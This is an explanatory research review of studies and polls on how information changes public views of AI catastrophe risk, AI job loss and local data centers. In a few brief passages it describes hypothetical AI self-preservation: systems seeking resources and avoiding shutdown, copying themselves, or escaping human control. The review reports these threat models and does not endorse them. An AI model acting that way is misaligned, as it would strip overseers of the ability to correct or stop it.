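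The skeptics first read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. The two sides debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a near-total, permanent collapse, so a future in which AI ruled over a large human population wouldn't count. This definition makes the estimates hard to compare with those at Harvard.

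Even the small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, the median estimate rose slightly but the mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent.

A lack of understanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched. Skeptics could explain that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue human aims and that systems with different goals might all seek resources and avoid shutdown. Concerned participants could explain that many things would have to go wrong quickly for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for catastrophe is mostly theoretical. Rosenberg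 and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, but 80 hours is already far more than any public campaign could ask for.

Both sides thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about how fast the world would change after that. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The two sides' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and 30 percent.

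The two sides also trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and put little weight on arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. Skeptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory, just as the 2026 Engagious focus groups responded to an actual break-in. One useful demonstration would be independent testers finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning by 2030 whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

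This is strong evidence that intelligent people can understand the case for catastrophe and still reject it. It is weaker evidence about the public, because the organizers chose these people for their disagreement and the skeptics had already debated AI risk in an earlier forecasting tournament. Someone who has never heard the argument has no earlier position to defend, which may be why the Harvard newcomers changed their views so much more in one evening.

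The exchange also shows that people can agree about policy without agreeing about the probability of catastrophe. One participant thought the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'." If many people think this way, a campaign could win support for safety rules without first persuading anyone that catastrophe is likely.

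### How to test the education claim properly

A proper test would recruit people without telling them that the study is about AI, so that it doesn't attract only those who already worry about AI. Before mentioning AI, the researchers would ask participants which issues matter most to them. They would then measure what participants know about AI risk, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and which policies they support.

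Next, the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four lessons, each about an hour long:

- the case for and against catastrophic risk from AI
- everyday harms, such as fraud and job loss
- everyday harms first, followed by an explanation of how they might connect to catastrophic risk
- a subject unrelated to AI

The unrelated lesson shows how much people change just from answering the same questions again or following the news. The lesson on everyday harms shows whether any lesson critical of AI would have the same effect as one about catastrophe. Comparing the lesson that connects the two with the lesson on catastrophe alone would test whether it helps to start with what people already worry about. Advocates have argued over this without much evidence.

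A concerned expert and a skeptic could keep the material balanced by writing it together, with each approving the summary of their own side. The arguments that the two sides listed for Rosenberg and colleagues would make a good first draft.

The knowledge test should use an example that wasn't in the lesson. Someone who has learned about Hinton's carbon dioxide machine might have to explain why an AI that manages a hospital's schedule could resist shutdown, and then say which part of that explanation a skeptic would dispute. Graders shouldn't know which lesson each participant took.

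Policy questions should include trade-offs, which AP-NORC's question about human control did not. The researchers could ask whether people would accept slower medical research in return for independent testing of new AI systems, or have them divide a fixed budget among fighting phone fraud, retraining workers and monitoring advanced AI. The budget exercise would also show whether learning about catastrophe makes people spend less on addressing present harms.

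Finally, the researchers would repeat the questions six months later, again asking about priorities before mentioning AI. In Jain's survey, 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 9 percent, the researchers would need about 1,200 people per lesson to answer the final survey. If 40 percent dropped out, they would have to start with about 2,000 per lesson, or 8,000 in all. Twice that many people were interviewed to find participants for the Meta forum, but only 1,545 attended. An hour-long online lesson would be much easier to run at this scale than a weekend of discussion.

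If people passed the knowledge test but their beliefs didn't change, the information-deficit model would be wrong about AI catastrophe. If their beliefs changed but their priorities didn't, they would resemble the many voters in Jain's survey who think extinction is likely and still put other issues first. The results would support the education claim only if the lesson on catastrophe changed knowledge, beliefs, priorities and policy choices more than the other lessons did, and narrowed the gap between catastrophic and everyday concerns for at least those six months.

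## Whether forecasts of advanced AI change views on job policy

Americans have become much more pessimistic about what AI will do to jobs. When Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults in March 2026, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than in April 2025. Fewer workers worry about their own jobs, but that share has also grown. Thirty percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier, and 48 percent weren't concerned at all. Quinnipiac had found almost no change in this kind of worry between 2023 and April 2025.

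A later poll shows the same trend. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers told Gallup that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before. A dpa-AFX article with the same title adds that Gallup did the interviews in August 2026, and that the figure was 13 percent when Gallup first asked in 2017. Workers' worries about layoffs, shorter hours and lower wages hardly changed over the past year, so the increase isn't just general gloom about the economy. Workers under 45 were more worried about technology than older ones (34 percent against 19 percent).

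Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 79 percent of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. An advocate might expect these voters to support particular policies more if they were told how soon the losses could come.

### Forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts of advanced AI change views on job policy, using a survey experiment on 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to a control group, which received no forecast, or to one of three groups that read a short text about transformative AI. The term means AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers,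 legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about job loss. They also said whether they supported a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), limits on automation, public money for retraining, and more funding for AI research.

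According to the abstract reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three texts together raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change policy preferences. Earlier dates generally produced no more concern than later ones, and no more support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation. UC Merced's news story *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious," but it also says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, so the abstract is more reliable on this point. Some readers predicted that automation would come a little sooner, but the forecasts didn't meaningfully change when people expected jobs to disappear.

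UC Merced calls the increase in concern modest but gives no figure. The study's size limits how large an effect on policy views it could have missed. If the four groups were about equal, each had roughly 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, comparing two such groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points. Comparing everyone who read a forecast with the control group would usually detect a difference of about 6 or 7 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large shift in support for basic income, but it could easily have missed a rise of 3 points.

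People changed their beliefs a little without changing the policies they wanted. The text was about jobs, the theme that did best in the Seismic Foundation's message test. If information doesn't change policy views on a subject people already care about, public education about extinction may well do no better. However, people might be easier to influence on a subject where they have no settled opinion.

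### Earlier experiments on automation

Zhang had found much the same thing five years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that making people more aware of workplace automation neither reduced their opposition to globalization nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), she got this result in three studies. People kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation threatened more jobs than either. Other researchers hadn't yet reviewed the paper, and the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh call its findings on policy inconclusive in a later study.

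*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) used a larger and more representative sample of 2,977 Americans, who read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off 20 percent of its workers. Some read that machines would do part of the work, while the control group read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs. Learning that machines were the cause didn't increase support for retraining, financial help for the unemployed, higher taxes on firms or regulation of how firms operate.

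Ladreit designed the study to detect an effect as small as 0.13 standard deviations. It shows that people don't want more government help when a machine causes layoffs than when the cause is unknown. But because everyone in the study read about layoffs, it doesn't show whether news of job losses itself makes people want more help. Menon and Zhang's control group read no forecast, so their experiment is a better test of that.

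### Why forecasts might not change policy views

Menon and Zhang suspect that people didn't believe the more alarming forecasts, which would explain why only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 text also raised more worry than the 2026 text about losing a job within the next decade. This is strange, because a forecast for 2060 is no reason to expect to lose a job by 2034. Perhaps readers found the text credible, got a general sense that AI threatens jobs, and ignored the date. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared several groups on several questions.

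Other surveys give conflicting evidence on whether the public finds early dates hard to believe. In Sweden, Fors Connolly and colleagues found that many people who expected human-level AI thought it was more than 20 years away. But *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of surveys by the Sentience Institute, reports that in 2023 the median American expected human-level AI in five years. If that was still true in 2024, the typical participant would have learned nothing new from a forecast for 2030, and should have found a forecast for 2060 reassuring. Menon and Zhang didn't vary who made the forecast, so their experiment can't show how much credibility mattered.

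People may also expect AI to take jobs but not their own, as the gap between Quinnipiac's 70 and 30 percent suggests. Ladreit found direct evidence of this when her article about automation made readers more worried about American jobs in general, but no more likely to think that machines would replace them personally. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers, similarly found that workers tended to agree that particular technologies would displace jobs, but were neutral about the effect on their own job security and on jobs in their communities. The paper suggests that some of those who agreed were just endorsing a familiar story about robots.

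Feeling safe at work can't fully explain the lack of change, because people often support help for others. They might do so if they thought those others had been treated unfairly, but Ladreit's readers didn't see automation as particularly unfair. Those who learned that machines were the cause were more likely to think the company's decision was justified.

Another possibility is that most people had already made up their minds about the policies. In Ladreit's control group, close to 75 percent supported retraining and financial help without any mention of machines, so a lesson had limited room to raise support. Republicans and Democrats also differed sharply, and people who thought inequality was unfair were more supportive of almost every policy. Opinions tied to party and beliefs about fairness are unlikely to change because of a forecast about technology.

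The text may also have been too short to teach people much. It told them that experts expected AI to replace workers, but not whether retraining or a basic income would help. Someone could accept the forecast and still think that a retrained clerk would lose the next job to AI too. A longer lesson could cover this, but it might not make people more worried, since AI experts are more optimistic about jobs than the public is. Length is probably not the main problem, because a single number changed policy views in another experiment.

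### When information did change policy views

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent. The researchers then told half of the participants the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey, and how it compared with their own estimate. For some participants, they attributed this average of workers' guesses to expert economists at the University of Oxford.

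The effect depended on how far the figure differed from a person's own estimate. Workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought wanted higher income taxes, a larger basic income and more public funding for retraining. When the figure was 50 to 100 points above their own estimate, they raised their preferred average tax rate by 4 percentage points and slightly more than doubled the basic income they wanted. Surprises that large must be rare, because someone would have to see almost no risk in an occupation where the average estimate was above 50 percent.

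Several differences could explain why Golin and Rauh found an effect and Menon and Zhang didn't. The most obvious is that Golin and Rauh told people about their own occupation, which made it harder to think that only others were at risk. However, Ladreit reports that Zhang's 2019 experiment also told people about their own chances of losing their job, and that this had no effect on their policy views. Personal relevance may therefore help but not be enough on its own.

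Golin and Rauh also asked how high people wanted taxes and a basic income to be. Asking for amounts can reveal smaller changes in opinion than asking whether people support a policy, because someone who already favors a basic income can still come to want a bigger one.

Golin and Rauh also knew what each person believed beforehand, so they could separate the effects of good news from those of bad news, while Menon and Zhang's main results are averages over everyone who read a given text. If a forecast for 2030 alarmed people who had expected transformative AI in 2060 but reassured those who had expected it in 2026, the two effects could have partly cancelled out. A teacher faces the same difficulty, since a lesson may be bad news for one student and good news for another.

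The same figure changed views on taxes and basic income more when Golin and Rauh attributed it to people in similar jobs than when they attributed it to the Oxford economists. This tests the messenger's effect more directly than Field's survey of AI experts does. Though small, the difference suggests that campaigners may not need a famous expert to talk about jobs.

Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. They were also less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election. Frightening people may therefore not help win elections, since those who want more from the government may be less inclined to vote for it. In Germany, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that telling tax advisors about automation raised their planned investment in specialized training by about 1.7 percentage points.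 So people can respond to a warning by preparing on their own, without asking the government for anything.

### Slowing technology or compensating workers

Some studies suggest that people who feel threatened by technology would rather slow it down than receive compensation. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that people in Spain who were concerned about technology wanted to slow its introduction, but found little evidence that they wanted more generous benefits. On average, respondents were positive about new technology at work, and few wanted to slow it. Ladreit also describes a 2022 experiment by Wu, in which a story about automation increased support for restricting companies' use of new technology but on average had no effect on views about trade or immigration.

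This pattern isn't consistent. Menon and Zhang found no effect on support for limits on automation, but Golin and Rauh found an effect on support for compensation. A 2021 British experiment by Jeffrey may help explain the mixed results. As Golin and Rauh summarize it, discussing automation in a way that made people think about fairness increased their support for redistribution. Ladreit's article said little about whether the company had treated its workers fairly, and her readers mostly thought it was within its rights. People may need a reason to think the losses are unjust before they want the government to compensate for them.

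Surveys that provide no information show a stronger link between fear and policy views, but they are a poor guide to what information would do. In Golin and Rauh's control group, workers who saw no risk of losing their job to automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those who were certain of losing it wanted a rate of about a third. *What is Work For?*, an October 2026 study of four countries, also finds that workers who fear AI want more redistribution if they work mainly for the money or mainly because they value the work itself. In both studies, the workers who were afraid may have had less secure jobs to begin with.

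### What the 2024 experiment can't show about late 2026

Menon and Zhang's participants read a forecast for 2026 when that year was two years away. By autumn 2026, people could compare the forecast with what had happened. dpa-AFX reports that unemployment was steady at 4.1 percent and that AI's overall effect on employment was still modest, though companies were hiring fewer junior workers in the most exposed occupations. Someone who remembers hearing that AI would soon replace teachers and nurses might be more skeptical of the next forecast, but a recent graduate who can't find a programming job might find it easier to believe.

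Many people have also had far more experience of AI at work since 2024. In Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026, reported in Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job within five years. Makridis concludes that using AI raises anxiety, except where managers are well organized. An alternative explanation is that people use AI most in the jobs it can do best. If Makridis is right, workers are learning about the risk to their own jobs by watching AI do their tasks, which is closer to Golin and Rauh's information than to a forecast about the whole economy.

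Repeated polls give only a rough idea of whether policy views have followed. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, while the share telling Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent. That 5-point rise is barely larger than the polls' combined margin of error. The question was also about regulation in general, so people could have been thinking of deepfakes or data centers. The polls tentatively suggest that demand for regulation grew much less than pessimism about jobs, perhaps because demand was already so high.

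### Learning that AI may escape control

In all these experiments, people were told that machines might do their work. In that scenario, AI does what its owners want, but workers lose their income. The fear of catastrophe is that AI might stop doing what anyone wants. Retraining and basic income could help with the first danger but would do nothing about the second, since both depend on people still running the economy and the government.

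A lesson on loss of control could raise or lower support for these policies. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will surpass people at nearly all mental work should expect it to take most office jobs, and might want a basic income as a result. Another person might decide that retraining workers is pointless if humanity may not survive, and prefer to spend the money on controlling AI.

No published experiment appears to have taught people that AI might escape human control and then measured their views on job policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI governance, and Wilson asked about federal regulation, but none of them asked about retraining or basic income. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined whether Americans' trust and perceptions of risk predicted support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. It didn't cover job policy, and it measured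 existing opinions without trying to change them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people connect the two subjects. CBS News found in September 2026 that concern about AI taking jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents in seven countries preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation about as strongly for AI at work as for AI in policing and warfare. But "safety" at work could mean protection from surveillance or faulty machines as easily as protection from unemployment. Respondents also had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies for AI at work.

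Among job policies, a lesson about loss of control is most likely to change views on limits on AI, because slowing development could protect jobs and also give people more time to learn how to control advanced systems. The four-lesson experiment described in the previous section could test this if researchers added questions about retraining, basic income and limits on automation. They should ask about each policy separately, because a lesson on catastrophe might raise support for limits while lowering support for retraining, and a single score for "job policy" would hide both changes.

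## Whether concern about AI safety changes views on data centers

AI companies need very large data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train new models and run them for customers, so anyone who wants to slow AI down has a reason to stop them from being built. Data centers are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can vote on directly. They place considerable demands on the surrounding area. Clark and Halsey (2026) write in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that a 100-megawatt site, which is modest for the largest operators, can use as much electricity as 90,000 homes.

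### How many people oppose one nearby

The share of American adults who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Only 14 percent supported them. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed, as were 70 percent of adults under 30. An August survey by the news outlet Heatmap put opposition at 75 percent, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

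Some polls find majority opposition to data centers, but Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 46 percent would oppose one in their community and 26 percent would support one. Data centers still had less support than any of the nine other kinds of project in the survey, including power plants and shopping malls.

Two surveys from late 2025 show how much the wording of a question can affect support for data centers. In November, Harvard researchers asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of large project in their area. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61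 for e-commerce warehouses. A month later, more than 60 percent of registered voters in Clark and Halsey's survey for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) opposed a data center in their area. The Caltech question specified a "hyperscale" data center and came after an introduction saying that a Microsoft site in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month. That introduction probably explains much of the difference.

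### Why people object

Most of the reasons people give for their views on data centers are everyday concerns. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds if a company proposed one nearby. Of these, 58.8 percent chose higher energy or water prices and 50.4 percent chose environmental harm such as pollution, but only 27.1 percent chose new jobs. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults to explain their views in their own words for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Among opponents in both parties, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words, and "noise" and "pollution" also came up often.

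The Harvard survey suggests that electricity bills matter less than politicians assume. Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise local electricity prices. People who expected prices to fall were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected them to rise, but about half of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute. (Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) says it was twice as important as prices.)

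But "quality of life" is vague. Someone who dislikes the idea of a data center for any reason will probably say it would make the area a worse place to live, so the answer may partly restate the opposition rather than explain it.

Researchers disagree about whether people who oppose data centers are also objecting to AI. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, thinks people judge data centers as they judge any big industrial project. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It reports that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but use a data center proposal to pass judgment on the AI industry.

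The Virginia institute's June survey may have encouraged that kind of answer by asking about a data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology." It also listed five possible influences on people's opinions, including AI development, and nearly 80 percent said all five had affected them. Yet AI wasn't among the words opponents used most in their own explanations.

In the Annenberg surveys, too, opposition to data centers does not seem to be mainly a judgment about AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, while general views of AI and demand for regulation stayed the same. Frequent AI users were less negative about AI's effect on the country, but 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, nearly the same as the 64 percent among people who never used AI. Many people seem to have changed their policy preference, the fourth of the education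 claim's five steps, without changing what they believe about AI.

Even people's opinions of AI itself may have nothing to do with catastrophe. In a May 2026 poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 30 percent of voters chose job destruction as their top concern about AI, 28 percent chose deepfakes and 20 percent chose cybersecurity. Fewer voters chose the destruction of humanity, which was also on the list, than any of these.

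### Three voters who accept the argument

The education claim rests on the assumption that people who understand catastrophic risk will support policies that reduce it. It doesn't cover whether they should want a data center in their town. Suppose that Maria, Daniel and Ruth have all studied the argument that advanced AI could escape human control and now believe it. A company wants to build a data center nearby, and the town is about to vote on a ban.

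Maria votes for the data center ban. Companies need enormous computing power to train more capable AI systems, so she thinks every site they lose gives researchers a little more time to learn how to control those systems. She would vote the same way even if the data center were silent and lowered her electricity bill.

Daniel would rather have safety rules than a ban. He thinks the danger comes from what companies do with the computers, and he wants independent testing, limits on the riskiest systems and a reliable way to shut them down. If the government required all that, he would accept the data center. He might prefer it to be in a country with strict rules, since inspectors can visit it and the authorities can cut its power.

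Ruth agrees with Maria that AI development should slow down, but she thinks a local ban would only move construction elsewhere. She votes against the ban, or doesn't vote, and writes to her senator about a national law.

A good deal of evidence supports Ruth's view. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a developer that withdrew its project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north. It also reports that OpenAI had announced a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans across the United States have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

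Maria could answer that local opposition has stopped more than those three. Heatmap counted over 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local objections, about 40 percent of all those that met local opposition. But some of them might not have gone ahead anyway. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think campaigns work best against speculative, early-stage proposals, while well-funded projects tend to survive (*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, 2026). In Saline Township, Michigan, for example, local officials voted to reject a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and got a settlement that let them build.

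All three voters learned the same thing, but they would give a pollster different answers about whether they wanted a data center nearby. If a lesson led equal numbers of people to respond like Maria and like Daniel, average support might not change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the lesson had no effect. Maria would also give the same answer as a neighbor who has never thought about superintelligence but can't stand the noise. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask what would change their minds, because quieter cooling fans might satisfy the neighbor but would make no difference to Maria.

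### Offering safety rules with the building

The AI Policy Institute, which favors a cautious approach to AI, has published the survey that comes closest to finding people like Daniel. It questioned 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026. For each question, they could choose one of two policies or say they weren't sure. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the full wording and results for three choices about data centers.

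| Policies offered | Result |
|---|---|
| No new data centers in your community, or data centers with no AI-specific regulation | 57% none, 21% without regulation, 22% not sure |
| No new data centers in your community, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% none, 47% with guardrails, 15% not sure |
| Data centers with no AI-specific regulation, or data centers with AI guardrails | 6% without regulation, 73% with guardrails, 20% not sure |

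Support for keeping data centers out was 19 points lower when the alternative came with guardrails than when it came without regulation. The survey's examples of guardrails were rules on safety, security and transparency, "protections against extreme risks," and help for workers, such as retraining. In the version without regulation, users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make it would face no new rules.

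The 19-point difference shows the effect of a better offer. Nobody taught these voters anything about AI between the two questions. Someone who refuses to buy a car without brakes but agrees to buy one with brakes hasn't necessarily learned anything about road safety. The education claim is about how people's responses to the same offer change when their knowledge changes.

The survey also doesn't show which part of the offer people liked. Some may have wanted protection against extreme risks, while others may have wanted retraining or simply found the word "guardrails" reassuring. The package made a surprisingly large difference given that it didn't mention electricity bills, water or noise, which opponents complain about most. The survey didn't mention any cost of the rules either. To find out whether AI safety has a special appeal, researchers could offer one group safety rules and another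 a guarantee that their bills won't rise.

The AI Policy Institute interprets its results rather generously. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from the question in the last row of the table, which didn't give people the option of keeping data centers out. When people did have that option, 54 percent of Republicans chose the data center with guardrails, and Democrats split evenly, 44 to 44.

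Even so, the survey suggests that both Maria's and Daniel's positions are common. Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it grows more powerful, and that Congress should address it. The published results indicate that everyone answered all of these questions. If so, at least 31 percent of the sample both agreed with that statement and chose the data center with guardrails, because the 84 percent who agreed and the 47 percent who chose that option add up to 131 percent. By the same arithmetic, at least 22 percent agreed with the statement and wanted no data center. People who believe in the risk can evidently hold different views of data centers, though many of these respondents may not have thought much about loss of control, since such a statement is easy to agree with.

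The AI Policy Institute found a similar preference when it asked about AI itself. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose safety rules for advanced AI over a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. A poll that leaves out the option of safety rules will therefore find many more people like Maria.

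In real life, people also have to believe the offer. One respondent quoted in Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* complained that large companies get huge tax breaks "and then do not follow through with the jobs." Someone who expects companies to break their promises may reject a data center even if it comes with promised guardrails.

### Facts about water and offers of money

University of Virginia researchers have studied what would win people over to data centers. In one experiment, they examined which kinds of community investment the public would prefer from a technology company. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions and asked for their views before and after presenting material. This design is stronger than the AI Policy Institute's because the earlier answers show where each person started and random assignment makes the groups comparable. The institute's October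 summary describes the experiment but doesn't report which investment worked best, or how well. Whatever the results, an offer of investment changes what the town would get, just as guardrails do.

The same researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000 overall and $50,000 among households earning over $150,000 a year. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

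These prices give some evidence of people's motives. A person who thinks a building will help bring about human extinction shouldn't change her mind for $10,000, but that could be reasonable compensation for years of noise or higher bills. Another 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million. Some of them may think as Maria does, but others may love the countryside around them or dislike the idea that a company could buy their support.

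The Virginia institute has a stake in the subject. It argues that US national security depends on data centers and treats public opinion as a resource the industry needs, like land or water. *Published Research*, from UVA's Batten school of public policy, describes a National Security Data and Policy Institute, which appears to be the same body, as a partnership with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

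Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a poll that tested facts instead of payments. Pollsters told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many use the same water for up to ten years, then asked whether knowing this changed their view. Thirty-seven percent said it made them more supportive and 6 percent said less, which the center reports as a net shift of 31 points. A statement about local benefits, such as community funds, jobs and better power lines, produced a net shift of 28 points.

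The center concludes that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts." This is the information-deficit model again, but here the industry's critics are the ones who supposedly lack knowledge. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think education will make the public more worried, while advocates of data centers think the opposite.

The Rainey test is weak evidence for either view. Like Noah Wilson's pilot study, it relied on people's reports of how their own opinions had changed and had no comparison group. Support didn't necessarily rise by 31 points, because that figure includes supporters who came to like data centers a little more and opponents who became slightly less hostile but would still vote no. Everyone in the poll also heard a series of favorable arguments, one of which began with the claim that people had spread a lot of lies about data centers.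 The Rainey Center isn't neutral. In a report on an earlier survey, it recommended that a White House plan to have data centers supply their own power should be central to "every data center advocacy effort."

The Caltech survey included a better but narrow test. Clark and Halsey wanted to know whether people object to the Iowa site's water use because they don't know how much other users need. All respondents read how much water and electricity the site had used. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third read a similar comparison for the electricity. The comparisons made little difference, and opposition stayed above 60 percent in every group.

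Facts about water might still be useful. Seven golf courses may sound like very little and 17 swimming pools like a lot, so the two comparisons could have cancelled each other out. The Rainey statement was also more reassuring, since it said that many sites need almost no new water. But the Caltech researchers asked each group for its view of the data center rather than how much people's views had changed, and by that stricter measure more information had almost no effect.

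All these studies either teach people about data centers or offer them something in return for accepting one. None explains why a powerful AI system might escape human control. No experiment seems to have explained catastrophic risk to people and then measured their views on data centers, so nobody knows whether the lesson would produce more people like Maria, Daniel or Ruth.

### A bill that joins the two concerns

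On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that could appeal to people who fear extinction and people who fear their next electricity bill. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explains that it would immediately impose a national data center moratorium, meaning a legal halt to building new data centers, in this case ones for AI. The halt would last until strong national safeguards ensured that:

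- AI is safe and effective, and companies don't release products that threaten people's health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics
- AI doesn't raise electricity or utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. A national halt would stop companies from moving to the next county, and the export ban would make it harder for them to move abroad, which partly addresses Ruth's objection. She could consistently vote against her town's ban and support this bill, so we would learn little about her view of a national moratorium from a poll about local data centers.

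Many other Americans may not mind if construction moves abroad. The Rainey Center told voters that companies might build data centers in other countries, including China, if the United States didn't build enough. Forty-eight percent still wanted to put local concerns about electricity and water first, while 28 percent wanted to make building at home easier. Moving a data center overseas would satisfy someone worried about her water supply, but someone worried about losing control of AI may consider it worse than building at home.

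The sponsors emphasized different harms. Sanders spoke of the future of humanity and of billionaires making decisions for everyone else, while Ocasio-Cortez listed surveillance, sexual deepfakes and inflated electricity bills. Their announcement doesn't name any organizations that endorsed the bill, but it notes that Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had said they would favor slowing down if others did too. Neither the letter nor those statements amount to support for a halt to construction. However, Understanding AI reports that AI safety activists who spoke at a San Francisco protest that month, including its organizer Michaël Trazzi, were excited to have "Bernie on our side." The Republican senator Josh Hawley said the proposal was getting at a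 real concern but did not endorse it.

AI safety advocates have a strong practical reason to seek allies. The San Francisco protest, the largest of its kind in US history, drew about 200 people. Six months earlier, hundreds had attended a planning meeting about one data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting lasted past two in the morning. The township later imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew.

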